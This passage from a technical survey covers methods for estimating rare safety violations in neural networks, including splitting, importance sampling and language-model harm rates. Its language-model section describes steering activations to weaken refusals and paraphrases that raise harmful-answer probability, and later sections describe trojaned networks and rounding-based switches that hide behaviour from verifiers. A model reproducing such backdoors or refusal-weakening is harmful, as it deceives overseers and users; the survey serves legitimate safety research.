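Wang and Tsiotras report that PV answered 92% of questions on ACAS Xu within two minutes. Li and colleagues report that branch and bound, for which they cite PV, timed out after two hours on all nine ACAS Xu networks. The results are compatible because the tasks were different.

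Wang and Tsiotras asked only whether the safe probability was at least 95%, so PV could stop as soon as L reached 95% or U fell below it. If the true value is 99%, the gap can still be 4 points wide when PV stops. Li and colleagues instead ran the algorithm until no undecided box had a probability above 0.00001. With boxes that small, a gap of 0.076 contains at least 7,600 of them, so the search has to follow the boundary in great detail.

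Another difference is that Li and colleagues always halved the longest side of a box, while PV normally estimates which cut will help most. Their table also lists no interval for the runs that timed out, although the algorithm has a valid one at every step. In a second experiment, on networks with a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, they stopped the same baseline after 30 minutes and reported its intervals. The gaps between its lower and upper bounds ranged from 0.016 to 0.23, compared with 0.014 to 0.078 for the regression trees. The regression trees did better, but the baseline still gave useful bounds.

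Checking a probability against a threshold can also be hard. On five of the nine ACAS Xu networks, the interval that Li and colleagues computed contains 95%, so it would not be enough to answer the question that Wang and Tsiotras asked.

### When a sound method samples

Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound, so whenever it reports a safe probability of at least 95%, this is true. The proof assumes exact probabilities for the polytopes, but in their experiments they estimated each of these probabilities from 100,000 random samples, because exact computation can take too long. Each answer therefore has a confidence level, which exceeded 99.99% for over 99.5% of the answers. They also counted the remaining answers, with lower confidence, as successes.

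The calculated confidence is slightly too high. The calculation accounts only for the final estimate, but the algorithm checks its estimates after every split and stops once they pass, so it has many chances to pass by luck. Requiring a higher confidence at each check would correct this.

A method that relies on sampling also has to be compared with plain sampling. By the inequality that Wang and Tsiotras use, if at least 95.3% of 100,000 random inputs are safe, then the safe probability is at least 95% with 99.99% confidence. Running a small network on that many inputs takes well under a second. BaB-prob's estimates can need a larger margin, up to about 1.3 percentage points, because the sampling errors of many branches add up. Wang and Tsiotras used plain sampling as the ground truth when they checked the tools on small networks.

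As tested, BaB-prob therefore gives no stronger guarantee than sampling the network directly, even though its linear bounds are proven. PV and the regression-tree method avoid sampling in their final bounds because the probability of a box is easy to compute, but boxes work worse than other shapes when a network has hundreds of inputs. Extending intervals that hold with certainty to such networks would require guaranteed bounds on the probability of a polytope defined by many inequalities.

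## Estimating very small violation probabilities

For networks with hundreds of inputs, guaranteed intervals are rarely tight enough to show that a violation probability is as small as one in a billion. Researchers therefore estimate very small probabilities by sampling, using methods that steer the samples towards violations. These methods need far fewer runs of the network than plain sampling, but they can miss violations without any sign of it.

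### What plain sampling can rule out

When the violation rate p is small, Wilks's bound simplifies to the rule of three. If n samples contain no violation, the rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because the chance of n safe samples in a row is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3.

Showing that a violation rate is below 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion samples, all of them safe. Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁹ with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 billion. The relative standard error of plain sampling is about 1/√(np) for n samples and a violation rate p, so an error of 10% requires about 100 violations.

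Whether this is feasible depends on the network. Webb and colleagues drew 10 billion samples from a small network with six inputs in about three minutes. They needed about an hour to draw 5 million samples from an image classifier with two million parameters, and at that speed 3 billion would take 25 days.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published in 1951 for simulating particles, breaks a rare event into a series of common ones. Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. It needs a margin s(x), a number that is at least 0 exactly when the input x violates the property and that otherwise indicates how close x comes to a violation. For a digit classifier, the margin is the highest score of any wrong digit minus the score of the right one. The algorithm works as follows:

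1. Draw N random inputs and compute their margins.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% of the inputs reach, or 0 if more than 10% already violate the property. Record the share of inputs at or above the threshold.
3. Discard the inputs below the threshold, and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy many times with a Markov chain, a random walk like the one for estimating volumes, which here rejects any move to an input below the threshold. If the input distribution is not uniform, the chain also rejects some moves to less likely inputs.
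5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches 0, then multiply the recorded shares.

With thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0, the product estimates

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1))

In the running example, the output y reaches its maximum of 1 only at the corner (1, 1), and for c between 0 and 1, the share of the unit square with y ≥ c is (3/8)(1 − c)². Suppose a violation now means y ≥ 0.9999484, which makes the violation rate 10⁻⁹. If every threshold keeps exactly 10% of the inputs, the algorithm needs nine steps:

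| Step | Threshold for y | Share of the square at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.484 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 0.837 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 0.948 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 0.984 | 10⁻⁴ |
| … | … | … |
| 9 | 0.9999484 | 10⁻⁹ |

Suppose each step estimates a probability of 0.1 from 1,000 independent samples. Each estimate has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. Over nine independent steps, these variances add up to about 0.081, so the relative standard error of the product is √0.081, or about 28%. Plain sampling would need 1/(0.081 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁰ samples to reach the same relative error.

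Comparing 9,000 samples with 12 billion overstates the reduction in network runs, because the Markov chain also runs the network at every move. With 1,000 moves per copy in each round, the eight rounds between the nine steps take 8 million runs, about 1,500 times fewer than plain sampling. The advantage grows as violations get rarer. Compared with a rate of 10⁻⁹, a rate of 10⁻¹⁸ doubles the number of splitting steps to 18 and requires four times as many runs for the same relative error, while plain sampling needs a billion times as many.

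If the network has no violations, the thresholds would keep rising indefinitely, so the algorithm stops and returns zero once the running product falls below a chosen limit. In one experiment this limit was e^(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A positive estimate comes with actual violating inputs, which prove that the decision answer is SAT, but an estimate of zero does not prove UNSAT.

Webb and colleagues tested this on 500 properties of the six-input network, which predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 of them have violations. Splitting with 10,000 samples per step found a violation for all 172, typically in about three seconds, while 10 billion plain samples missed eight of them. The two methods' estimates agreed closely for the more common violations, where plain sampling is reliable.

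### When the samples miss a pocket

The calculation of the 28% error assumes that the samples at each step are independent and spread over everything above the current threshold. But they start as copies of a few survivors, and the chain needs enough moves to separate them. Webb and colleagues found that 250 moves gave acceptable estimates for an MNIST classifier and 1,000 gave highly accurate ones, while colour images with four times as many inputs needed more. Raising the share of samples that survive each step from 10% to 50% should reduce the variance, but it biased the estimates for rarer violations. It also raises the number of steps for a rate of 10⁻⁹ from nine to 30, so errors from leftover copies probably build up more.

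More moves do not help if following the margin leads away from the violations. Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1, and an output of at least 1 is a violation. The output has a broad hill centred at 0.3 that peaks at 0.9, and a spike at 0.8 that is two millionths wide at the base and reaches 2. Between them the output is 0. Violations occur only in the upper half of the spike, which is one millionth wide, so the violation rate is 10⁻⁶.

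The chance that any of 1,000 initial samples lands on the spike is about 0.2%. If none does, all the survivors are on the hill, the thresholds rise towards 0.9, and small moves never cross the flat stretch to the spike, so the algorithm returns zero. Repeating it would rarely reveal the error, since 30 runs would all return zero about 94% of the time. Three million plain samples, which take seconds on such a small network, would find a violation with 95% probability.

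With thresholds fixed in advance, the average over infinitely many runs would still be correct, because about one run in 500 hits the spike and typically returns an estimate hundreds of times too high, which offsets the runs that miss it. An unbiased estimator can therefore be badly wrong in nearly every run. If the hill also contained a few violations, the error would be harder to notice, because the algorithm would return genuine violating inputs and a positive estimate that left out the spike.

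Flat outputs cause a different problem. The network ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9) outputs exactly 0 on 99.5% of the unit square, so at least 10% of the samples tie at the threshold and the threshold cannot rise. Using the neuron's sum before the ReLU as the margin fixes this here, but a deep network may have no such simple replacement.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss violations whose total probability is below the stopping limit, and that it suits violations that arise by chance better than those an adversary looks for. The spike shows that it can also miss violations whose total probability is far above the limit.

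### Does any sampler have a guarantee?

Baluta and colleagues object that Monte Carlo methods lack soundness guarantees, since they cannot achieve an (ε, δ) count with polynomially many samples unless NP = RP. But this limit applies to every polynomial-time algorithm, and NPAQ avoids it only by calling a SAT solver. In hard cases, NPAQ runs out of time, whereas splitting returns an estimate with no indication that it may be wrong.

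Methods that only run the network on chosen inputs need very many runs to detect very rare violations reliably. Suppose the region is divided into a billion cells of equal probability. One network has no violations, and each of a billion others matches it everywhere except in a different cell, where it violates the property almost throughout. A million runs cover at most a million cells, so for a randomly chosen one of the billion networks, the method gets the same outputs as for the safe network at least 99.9% of the time, and gives the same answer. If it always reports that the safe network is safe, it needs about 950 million runs to be right about each of the others with 95% confidence.

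Plain sampling uses 3 billion runs, which is within a factor of about three of this limit. Splitting can use thousands of times fewer runs only because it assumes that moving toward smaller margins leads to the violations.

Confidence intervals still depend on this assumption. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, prove that the error of one form of splitting approaches a normal distribution as the number of samples grows, which can justify such intervals. But the width of an interval has to be estimated from the samples, so for the network with the spike, 30 runs that all return zero would give an interval of zero width around the wrong answer.

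### Testing only against a threshold

Another reply to the objection is to ask an easier question, whether the violation rate is at most a threshold θ. PROVERO, the sampling tool that Downing and colleagues compared with VerQ2, answers only this question. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) defines the tool's guarantee with a tolerance η and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the tool answers "yes" if the rate is at most θ and "no" if the rate is above θ + η. Between θ and θ + η, either answer is allowed.

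PROVERO uses plain random samples, so it needs no margin and no Markov chain. It saves samples by trying easy tests before hard ones. To distinguish rates of at most θ₁ from rates above θ₂, it draws

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

samples, which is small when θ₁ and θ₂ are far apart. It starts with wide intervals on either side of the threshold and halves them until one test gives a clear answer. It also divides δ among all the tests it might run, which is the kind of correction that BaB-prob's repeated checks lack.

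For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the paper calculates that direct estimation takes over 55 million samples, while PROVERO needs 4,246 if the true rate is 0.3. Direct estimation needs only about 10.6 million by Hoeffding's bound, but PROVERO still uses less than a thousandth as many.

The method saves samples only when the violation rate is far above the threshold. The experiments used θ = η = 0.001, where the last and largest test takes about 100,000 samples. With θ = η = 10⁻⁹, that test would take more than 100 billion. No choice of tests can avoid this, because a "yes" at that threshold applies to every cell in the argument above.

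At a threshold of 0.001, PROVERO scaled to large networks, including image classifiers with 15 to 50 million neurons. The paper also compares the largest perturbation at which PROVERO certified a violation rate below the threshold with the smallest perturbation at which an attack succeeded. For projected gradient descent, a standard attack, the correlation between the two sizes was 0.96 for one convolutional network and 0.69 for a larger one. Random sampling can therefore help rank networks by their resistance to attack, even though it does not find the nearest misclassified input.

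### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a proposal distribution q, under which violations are more common than under the real distribution p. Each violating sample x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and each safe sample counts as 0. The average of these values is an unbiased estimate of the violation probability, provided that q can produce every violation that p can.

In the running example with a rate of 10⁻⁹, all violations lie in the box with sides of 10⁻⁴ at the corner (1, 1). The box has area 10⁻⁸, so every sample drawn uniformly from it has weight 10⁻⁸, and one in ten is a violation. With 1,000 samples, the relative standard error is about 9.5%. Splitting had an error of 28% after 8 million runs.

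This works only because we know where the violations are. Suppose the proposal covers only the half of the box where x1 ≥ x2. Only a third of the violations lie there, so the estimate converges to a third of the true rate. The weights are all equal and the measured error is small, so we can't detect the mistake from the samples.

A common safeguard is to draw some samples from the original distribution as well. If 10% of the samples come from the whole square, the estimate is again correct on average. But only about one sample in 15 billion then lands on one of the missing violations, so in any realistic run the estimate is still a third of the true value.

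Importance sampling also becomes unstable with many input dimensions, because the weight is a product with one factor per dimension. If each factor raises the average squared weight by 1%, 784 independent dimensions raise it by a factor of about 2,400, and a few samples dominate the estimate. Webb and colleagues chose splitting partly for this reason.

### Rare outputs of language models

Language models have revived interest in these methods. They write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring tens of thousands of possible tokens and using the scores to choose one. Liu and colleagues note that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure with probability 10⁻⁹ per message would occur two or three times a day.

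*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a deliberately simple case, how often a small language model gives its highest score to one particular token on random inputs. The inputs are about 20 to 35 tokens long and come from one of eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish tokens in random order. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured with 4.3 billion samples for each distribution and model. Each method had to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling would have less than a 1% chance of producing a token of probability 10⁻⁷ even once.

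They compared four methods:

- *Independent token gradients.* This is importance sampling with a proposal that chooses each input token separately. It uses gradients to favour the tokens that, on average, raise the target's score.
- *Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling.* A Markov chain favours whole inputs with a high target score, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.
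- *Quadratic logit decomposition.* This method records the model's internal activations on random inputs and splits each into a component that favours the target and a remainder. It then combines every component with every remainder, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target.
- *Gaussian logit difference.* This baseline fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

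The two importance sampling methods did best, followed by the decomposition. The Gaussian baseline was barely better than always guessing a constant. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one based on independent token gradients did better on the smaller models and the one based on a Markov chain did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

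The decomposition can estimate the probability of a target output without finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero, but treating the output as random gives the right probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. The decomposition similarly assumes that the two parts of an activation are independent. If they are not, its estimate can be wrong however many samples it uses.

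*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the assumption of independence with multilevel splitting. The method samples activations from just before the model's final layer instead of texts, and the margin is the target's score minus the highest other score. On the same benchmark, the importance samplers often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The decomposition never returned zero, but it overestimated the probabilities, most strongly for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closest to the true values overall, though its estimates scattered more from token to token.

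The best method depends on how the evaluation penalises errors. Wu and Hilton's loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, so overestimating is safer. The decomposition beat splitting under that loss, but splitting won for all three models under squared error on a logarithmic scale. Wu and Hilton also used the true probabilities to adjust every method's estimates before scoring them, which removes estimates of zero. This adjustment probably explains much of the importance samplers' lead in their results, and nobody could make it in practice because the true probabilities would be unknown.

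Even the reference values are uncertain, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu also warn that their estimates do not certify anything. Splitting draws activations from a fitted distribution, and some of these activations may not correspond to any text.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Wu and Hilton's models always choose the highest-scoring token, so all the randomness comes from the input. Deployed chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can get thousands of harmless answers and then a harmful one. Most work in 2026 estimates how often this happens.

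In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. For each request, they compared 10,000 randomly sampled answers with the one a model gives when it always picks the most likely token. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Single likeliest answer | 10,000 random answers |
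|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

One study used importance sampling to estimate the probabilities with fewer samples, taking an unsafe version of the same model as the proposal distribution. It created this version by adding to the model's internal activations a vector that weakens the model's tendency to refuse. To keep the importance weights stable, the method can blend the two models' token probabilities or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

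Rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request about belittling someone because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², but the worst of 25 harmless-looking paraphrases reached 1.5 × 10⁻³. The first figure is far too small to check with 10,000 plain samples, which can check estimates only down to about 10⁻⁴. It may also be too low, because an importance sampler returns a tiny number when its proposal rarely produces the harmful answers that the original model would give.

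A rate for one wording is thus a poor guide to deployment. Jones and colleagues had proposed in 2025 to use extreme value statistics on a small test set to forecast the worst rate among a larger number of future requests. Angell and colleagues fed their own estimates into a similar calculation. If a share F(τ) of requests has a harm probability of at most τ, the highest harm probability among n new requests exceeds τ with probability 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The forecast worked well on 7,725 paraphrases, of which they used 30% to predict the rest. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request had paraphrases in both parts. The test therefore does not show how well the forecast works for new kinds of request.

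An automatic judge decides which answers are harmful, and its mistakes limit how small a probability can be measured. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, no estimate based on it will be much below 10⁻⁴, however good the sampling is.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain on whole texts. Each move cuts the current text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that makes unusual texts more common. The paper demonstrates the method on a small model of children's stories, estimating how often it produces text that is very hard to read. The chain makes local changes, so it too has trouble with isolated pockets of unusual texts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method found no examples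 of events with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

Their own method trains a copy of the model until it produces the rare event often, then uses the copy as the proposal distribution. (This team is not the one that built the solver for binarized networks.) If the copy were trained only to produce the event, it would repeat the few versions that are easiest to produce, and the importance weights for all the others would be huge. The training therefore also penalises departures from the original model, and adjusts the penalty according to how evenly the weights are spread. This check uses only the weights of texts the copy produces, so it can fail to detect a version that the copy never produces.

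The evaluation covers more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the simplest events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. With only 128 samples on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16).

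Liu and colleagues' method, Weighted Ensemble, applies splitting while the model is writing and needs no proposal distribution. It starts with N empty answers of weight 1/N and lets the model extend them. At set points, it groups the partial answers using signals from the model's internal activations. It then copies or drops answers so that each group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight among its answers. For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers look likely to become harmful and 990 do not. The 10 become 500 with a weight of 0.00002 each, and the 990 are reduced to 500 with a weight of 0.00198 each. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful finished answers.

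Weighted Ensemble needs no Markov chain, because the model continues each copy at random and the copies soon differ. The estimate is unbiased however the method groups the partial answers, so a poor signal affects only its variance. But as with the spike, the estimate is correct only on average over many runs. If the signal does not separate the partial answers that lead to harm from the rest, Weighted Ensemble loses its advantage over plain sampling, and most runs will again return zero.

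## When a small violating fraction supports a safety claim

Suppose an estimate shows that a network violates a property on one input in a million, and an engineer concludes that the network is safe enough to use. The conclusion needs five further assumptions:

- The measure behind the rate matches the inputs that the network meets in use.
- Nobody searches for violating inputs.
- The network makes few enough decisions.
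- The device computes the same function that the tool analysed.
- No violation is much worse than the others.

Each of these can be false even when the rate itself is correct.

### Inputs in use

A volume rate limits the violation probability in use only if real inputs are not too concentrated. Let M be the highest density of the real inputs, on a scale where uniform inputs have density 1. Then

P(violation) ≤ M · (violation rate by volume)

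In the running example with density 4·x1·x2, M is 4, so the bound is 4 × 9.375% = 37.5%, while the true probability is 26.8%. With the mirror-image density the bound is the same, but the true probability is 0.7%.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) applies this inequality to robot controllers. In its system, FEARL, a large model interprets images and instructions, and a small network with two layers of 32 neurons chooses the action. ε-ProVe searches for the safe part of the small network's input region.

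M can be very large. One of the robots has 11 distance sensors. If each reading stayed within half of its range, the inputs would fill 1/2,048 of the volume and M would be at least 2,048. The robot could then violate the property at every step even if the violation rate by volume were only 0.05%.

FEARL's results show that the volume can be a poor guide to what happens in use. At runtime, a shield (a program that replaces unsafe actions) checks the inputs outside the certified safe part.

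| Navigation controller | Certified share of the volume | Actions the shield replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% |
| Indoor, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 1.13% |

The controller with the largest certified volume needed the most corrections. The tasks and models differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but ranking these controllers by volume would have put them in the wrong order.

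One remedy is to use a realistic input distribution, as Li and colleagues do when they compute a guaranteed interval for normally distributed inputs. The interval is useful only to the extent that the distribution is realistic. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about testing robots in simulation, where the conclusions depend strongly on how representative the sampled conditions are.

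### Attackers

Unlike a proof that no violation exists, a small violation rate does not protect against someone who searches for violations. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, an attacker with a copy of the network has a 95% chance of finding a violation within about 3 million random inputs. An attacker who follows the network's gradients usually needs far fewer. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022), a gradient search found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that a complete verifier had found.

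A small violating fraction supports a safety claim against a weaker attacker who can only submit random inputs. If the fraction is 10⁻⁶, an attacker limited to 1,000 such inputs succeeds with probability at most 0.1%.

The main argument for counting anyway is that proofs of zero violations are rarely available, and a yes-or-no answer cannot separate candidates that all fail. Amir and colleagues trained 780 navigation networks, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training, and checked each for six properties, three about collisions and three about endless turning on the spot. They found that 778 networks violated at least one property. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) examined their five best agents for a simpler task. None collided in 100 random trials, yet the verifier found violations in all five.

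But yes-or-no answers can still distinguish between networks if the engineer asks several questions. In the study by Amir and colleagues, 28 networks passed all three collision checks and two passed all six checks. The team also used binary search to find how far away an obstacle must be before a network is sure to move forward. One of the two remaining networks needed twice the distance of the other. The search produces a graded score, and each of its steps is a proof, so it can rank networks without giving up protection against an attacker.

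### Repeated decisions

A rate of 10⁻⁶ per decision, over a million independent decisions, gives a probability of

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

that at least one violation occurs. FEARL's indoor robot decides four times a second, so it makes a million decisions in less than three days. Keeping the probability below 1% over that time requires a rate of about 10⁻⁸. By the rule of three, supporting that rate with 95% confidence takes 300 million samples without a violation.

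Successive decisions are not independent, since a robot's sensor readings barely change in a quarter of a second. If violations came in runs of 100 decisions, the chance of any violation over the million decisions would fall from 63% to about 1%, but each run would last 25 seconds. Dependence can also raise the chance. The only upper limit that holds for every kind of dependence is the number of decisions times the average rate, which is 100% here and 1% at a rate of 10⁻⁸.

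Many published guarantees are much too weak for repeated use. FEARL's settings allow violations on up to 0.5% of the certified volume. For the custom indoor controller, even with uniform inputs, this permits a violation rate of 0.5% × 78.9%, or 0.39%, per decision. If violations were independent across decisions, 86% of full-length episodes, which last 500 decisions, could contain one. The shielded robots had no violations in their simulated test episodes, but the certificate does not guarantee that result. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems but may miss rare events.

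### Arithmetic on the device

Verifiers usually analyse a network as a function on real numbers, but devices compute with rounded numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can bound the exact output correctly and still fail to bound the output of the deployed network. One reason is that the result of a rounded sum depends on the order and precision of the additions. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

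An attacker who supplies the network can use such a sum as a switch, so that the network behaves well in exact arithmetic but flips its answers on a particular kind of hardware. Szász and colleagues built networks of this kind, and all the verifiers they tested failed to detect the hidden behaviour. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the hardware would still round.

This problem affects a proof of zero violations as much as it affects a count. Without an attacker, rounding probably changes a violation rate only slightly, since it matters mainly for inputs whose output is very close to the threshold, but it can still turn a count of zero into a positive count.

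Sampling has an advantage here because an engineer can run random inputs on the device itself, so Hoeffding's bound applies to the deployed function. The result covers only that device and its software settings, since a switch could respond to a different device or different settings. Networks that use fixed-point arithmetic avoid much of the difficulty because their rounding is predictable.

### Severity

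A violation rate counts every violation equally, even when some do more harm than others. Suppose network A fails on one input in 1,000 and each failure does 1 unit of harm, while network B fails on one in 100,000 and each failure does 1,000 units. The expected harm per decision is 0.001 units for A and 0.01 for B, so B's is ten times as high despite its lower violation rate.

In *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) replace the single property with a hierarchy of tolerable errors. They tested an image classifier on 50 photographs, allowing every pixel value to change by up to 2/255. The strictest level requires the exact class, such as cat. The next permits confusion within groups such as mammals, and the loosest requires only that the network tell animals from vehicles.

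| Requirement | Exact class proved | Only the looser requirement proved | Violation found | No answer in 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact class | 27 | – | 11 | 12 |
| Same group | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Animal or vehicle | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

With the loosest requirement, the number of images with a violation falls from 11 to 1. Looser requirements are also easier to check, so fewer runs time out. These are still yes-or-no answers, but a tool could count the violations of each requirement to get separate rates for mild and serious errors.

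The analyst chooses the hierarchy, and the choices can be doubtful. This one lists "horse" under both mammals and land vehicles, so mistaking a horse for a truck counts as tolerable. The paper's main illustration groups stop signs with yield signs. Mistaking a yield sign for a stop sign causes some delay, but the opposite mistake could lead to a crash.

Sometimes the size of a violation matters more than its frequency. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) studies networks that choose settings for electricity grids and computes proven upper limits on how far each setting can break a physical constraint. The limits are larger than the worst violations in the test data, but they hold for every input in the region, including those an attacker might choose.

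### What NPAQ found

Baluta and colleagues used NPAQ, their approximate counter for binarized networks, to study robustness, trojans and fairness.

To measure robustness, they took each of 30 digit images, counted how many of the 5,051 images that differ from it in at most two pixels were misclassified, and averaged the counts. They compared four ordinary networks with versions hardened by adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data. They tested two hardening methods, each after one and five further rounds of training. In 11 of the 16 comparisons, the hardened network misclassified more images than the ordinary one. For the smallest network with one hidden layer, the average rose from 561 to between 615 and 960.

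The 11 increases are weaker evidence than they may appear. Under NPAQ's guarantee, two counts are certain to differ only if one estimate is more than 3.24 times the other, and no count was more than 1.9 times the one it was compared with. In the later tests against exact counts, NPAQ's errors stayed within 20%. If that also holds here, five of the 11 increases are too large to be counting errors.

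The trojan experiments compared an attack's success on test images with its success over all 2⁹⁶ black-and-white images that contain the attacker's trigger pattern. They covered 20 attacked networks, each saved at three stages of training. The table shows the results for one network.

| Rounds of training | Success on test images with the trigger | Success on all images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
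| 1 | 50.8% | 39.1% |
| 10 | 72.9% | 13.7% |
| 30 | 68.5% | 5.8% |

The two measures picked the same stage as the most successful for only 10 of the 20 networks, and chance alone would produce about seven matches. In the most extreme case, the attack worked on 77.7% of the test images and 0.19% of all images. An engineer who saw only the second figure would conclude that the trojan almost never works. Nearly all of the 2⁹⁶ images are noise, so that figure mostly reflects inputs unlike those the network is used on.

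To test fairness, researchers changed one sensitive feature in a census record and checked whether the network still predicted the same income group. The prediction changed for 19% of all possible records, averaged over four networks and three features.

| Change | Records with a different prediction, across the four networks |
|---|---|
| Married to divorced | 10.8% to 27.5% |
| Female to male | 10.8% to 25.1% |
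| White to Black | 15.1% to 21.8% |

The direction of the change varied between networks. In one, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income for 9.1% of records and lowered it for 2.1%. In another, the same change raised it for 5.8% and lowered it for 10.2%. For marital status, the paper's text and table disagree. The text describes a change from low to high income after a divorce, but the table, read the same way as for the other two features, shows predicted income falling in all four networks.

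NPAQ estimated the shares of unchanged, higher and lower predictions separately, and for every network and feature the three shares add up to between 98% and 103%, so the estimates are probably much more accurate than the guarantee requires. The choice of inputs is a bigger concern, because the count includes combinations of features that no real person has. The dataset has 48,842 real records, and changing the feature in each one and rerunning the network would measure the effect on actual people within seconds.

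### Choosing, shielding and training

There is some evidence on three of the uses that Marzari and colleagues proposed for counts.

When comparing two networks, a lower violation rate does not reliably mean safer behaviour. The ranking also depends on the region, as it did in the tests by Downing and colleagues. In NPAQ's tests, the network with layers of 100 and 50 neurons had fewer misclassified images than the network with a single layer of 100 when up to two pixels could change (518 against 561). With exactly five changed pixels, the larger network had the higher rate (24.0% against 22.3%), although NPAQ timed out on four of its images.

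*Shielding.* A shield depends on where the violations are, and counting them helps little. The 2024 method of Corsi and colleagues uses ε-ProVe to find boxes that look safe, confirms them with a complete verifier, and activates the shield only outside them. In a simple simulated world, a permanent shield multiplied computing time by 31 to 40, and the selective shield by 13 to 22. In a robot navigation task, selective shielding reduced the factor from about 4.5 to between 1.5 and 3.6. The team skipped the complete verifier for that task, so its safe boxes have only a statistical guarantee. They also found that a larger unsafe region did not necessarily mean more shield interventions.

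FEARL's trial on a physical robot gives the most direct evidence that a shield of this kind prevents harm. Over 18 runs, the robot collided in 27.8% of runs without the shield and in none with it, and reached its goal in 61.1% either way. With so few runs, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15%. The certificate adds little here, because the team used only 100 samples per box. By Wilks's bound, 100 safe samples give 39% confidence that at least 99.5% of a box is safe, far below the 97.6% they report.

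*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) uses a violation rate to penalize a robot during training. When the robot enters a risky state, the method samples nearby states, runs the network on them and subtracts the share of unsafe choices from the reward. The robot therefore learns from collisions that could have happened but didn't. Networks trained this way visited far fewer unsafe states than those that learned only from actual collisions. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same kind of penalty. Both methods estimate the rate by plain sampling because computing it formally takes too long inside the training loop.

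A low violation rate on the properties used in training does not extend to others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) trained a simulated surgical robot with safety requirements and reduced the mean violation rate from 27% to 3.07%. Some versions were trained on only a subset of the properties, and these had no violations of that subset but much higher violation rates on the rest.
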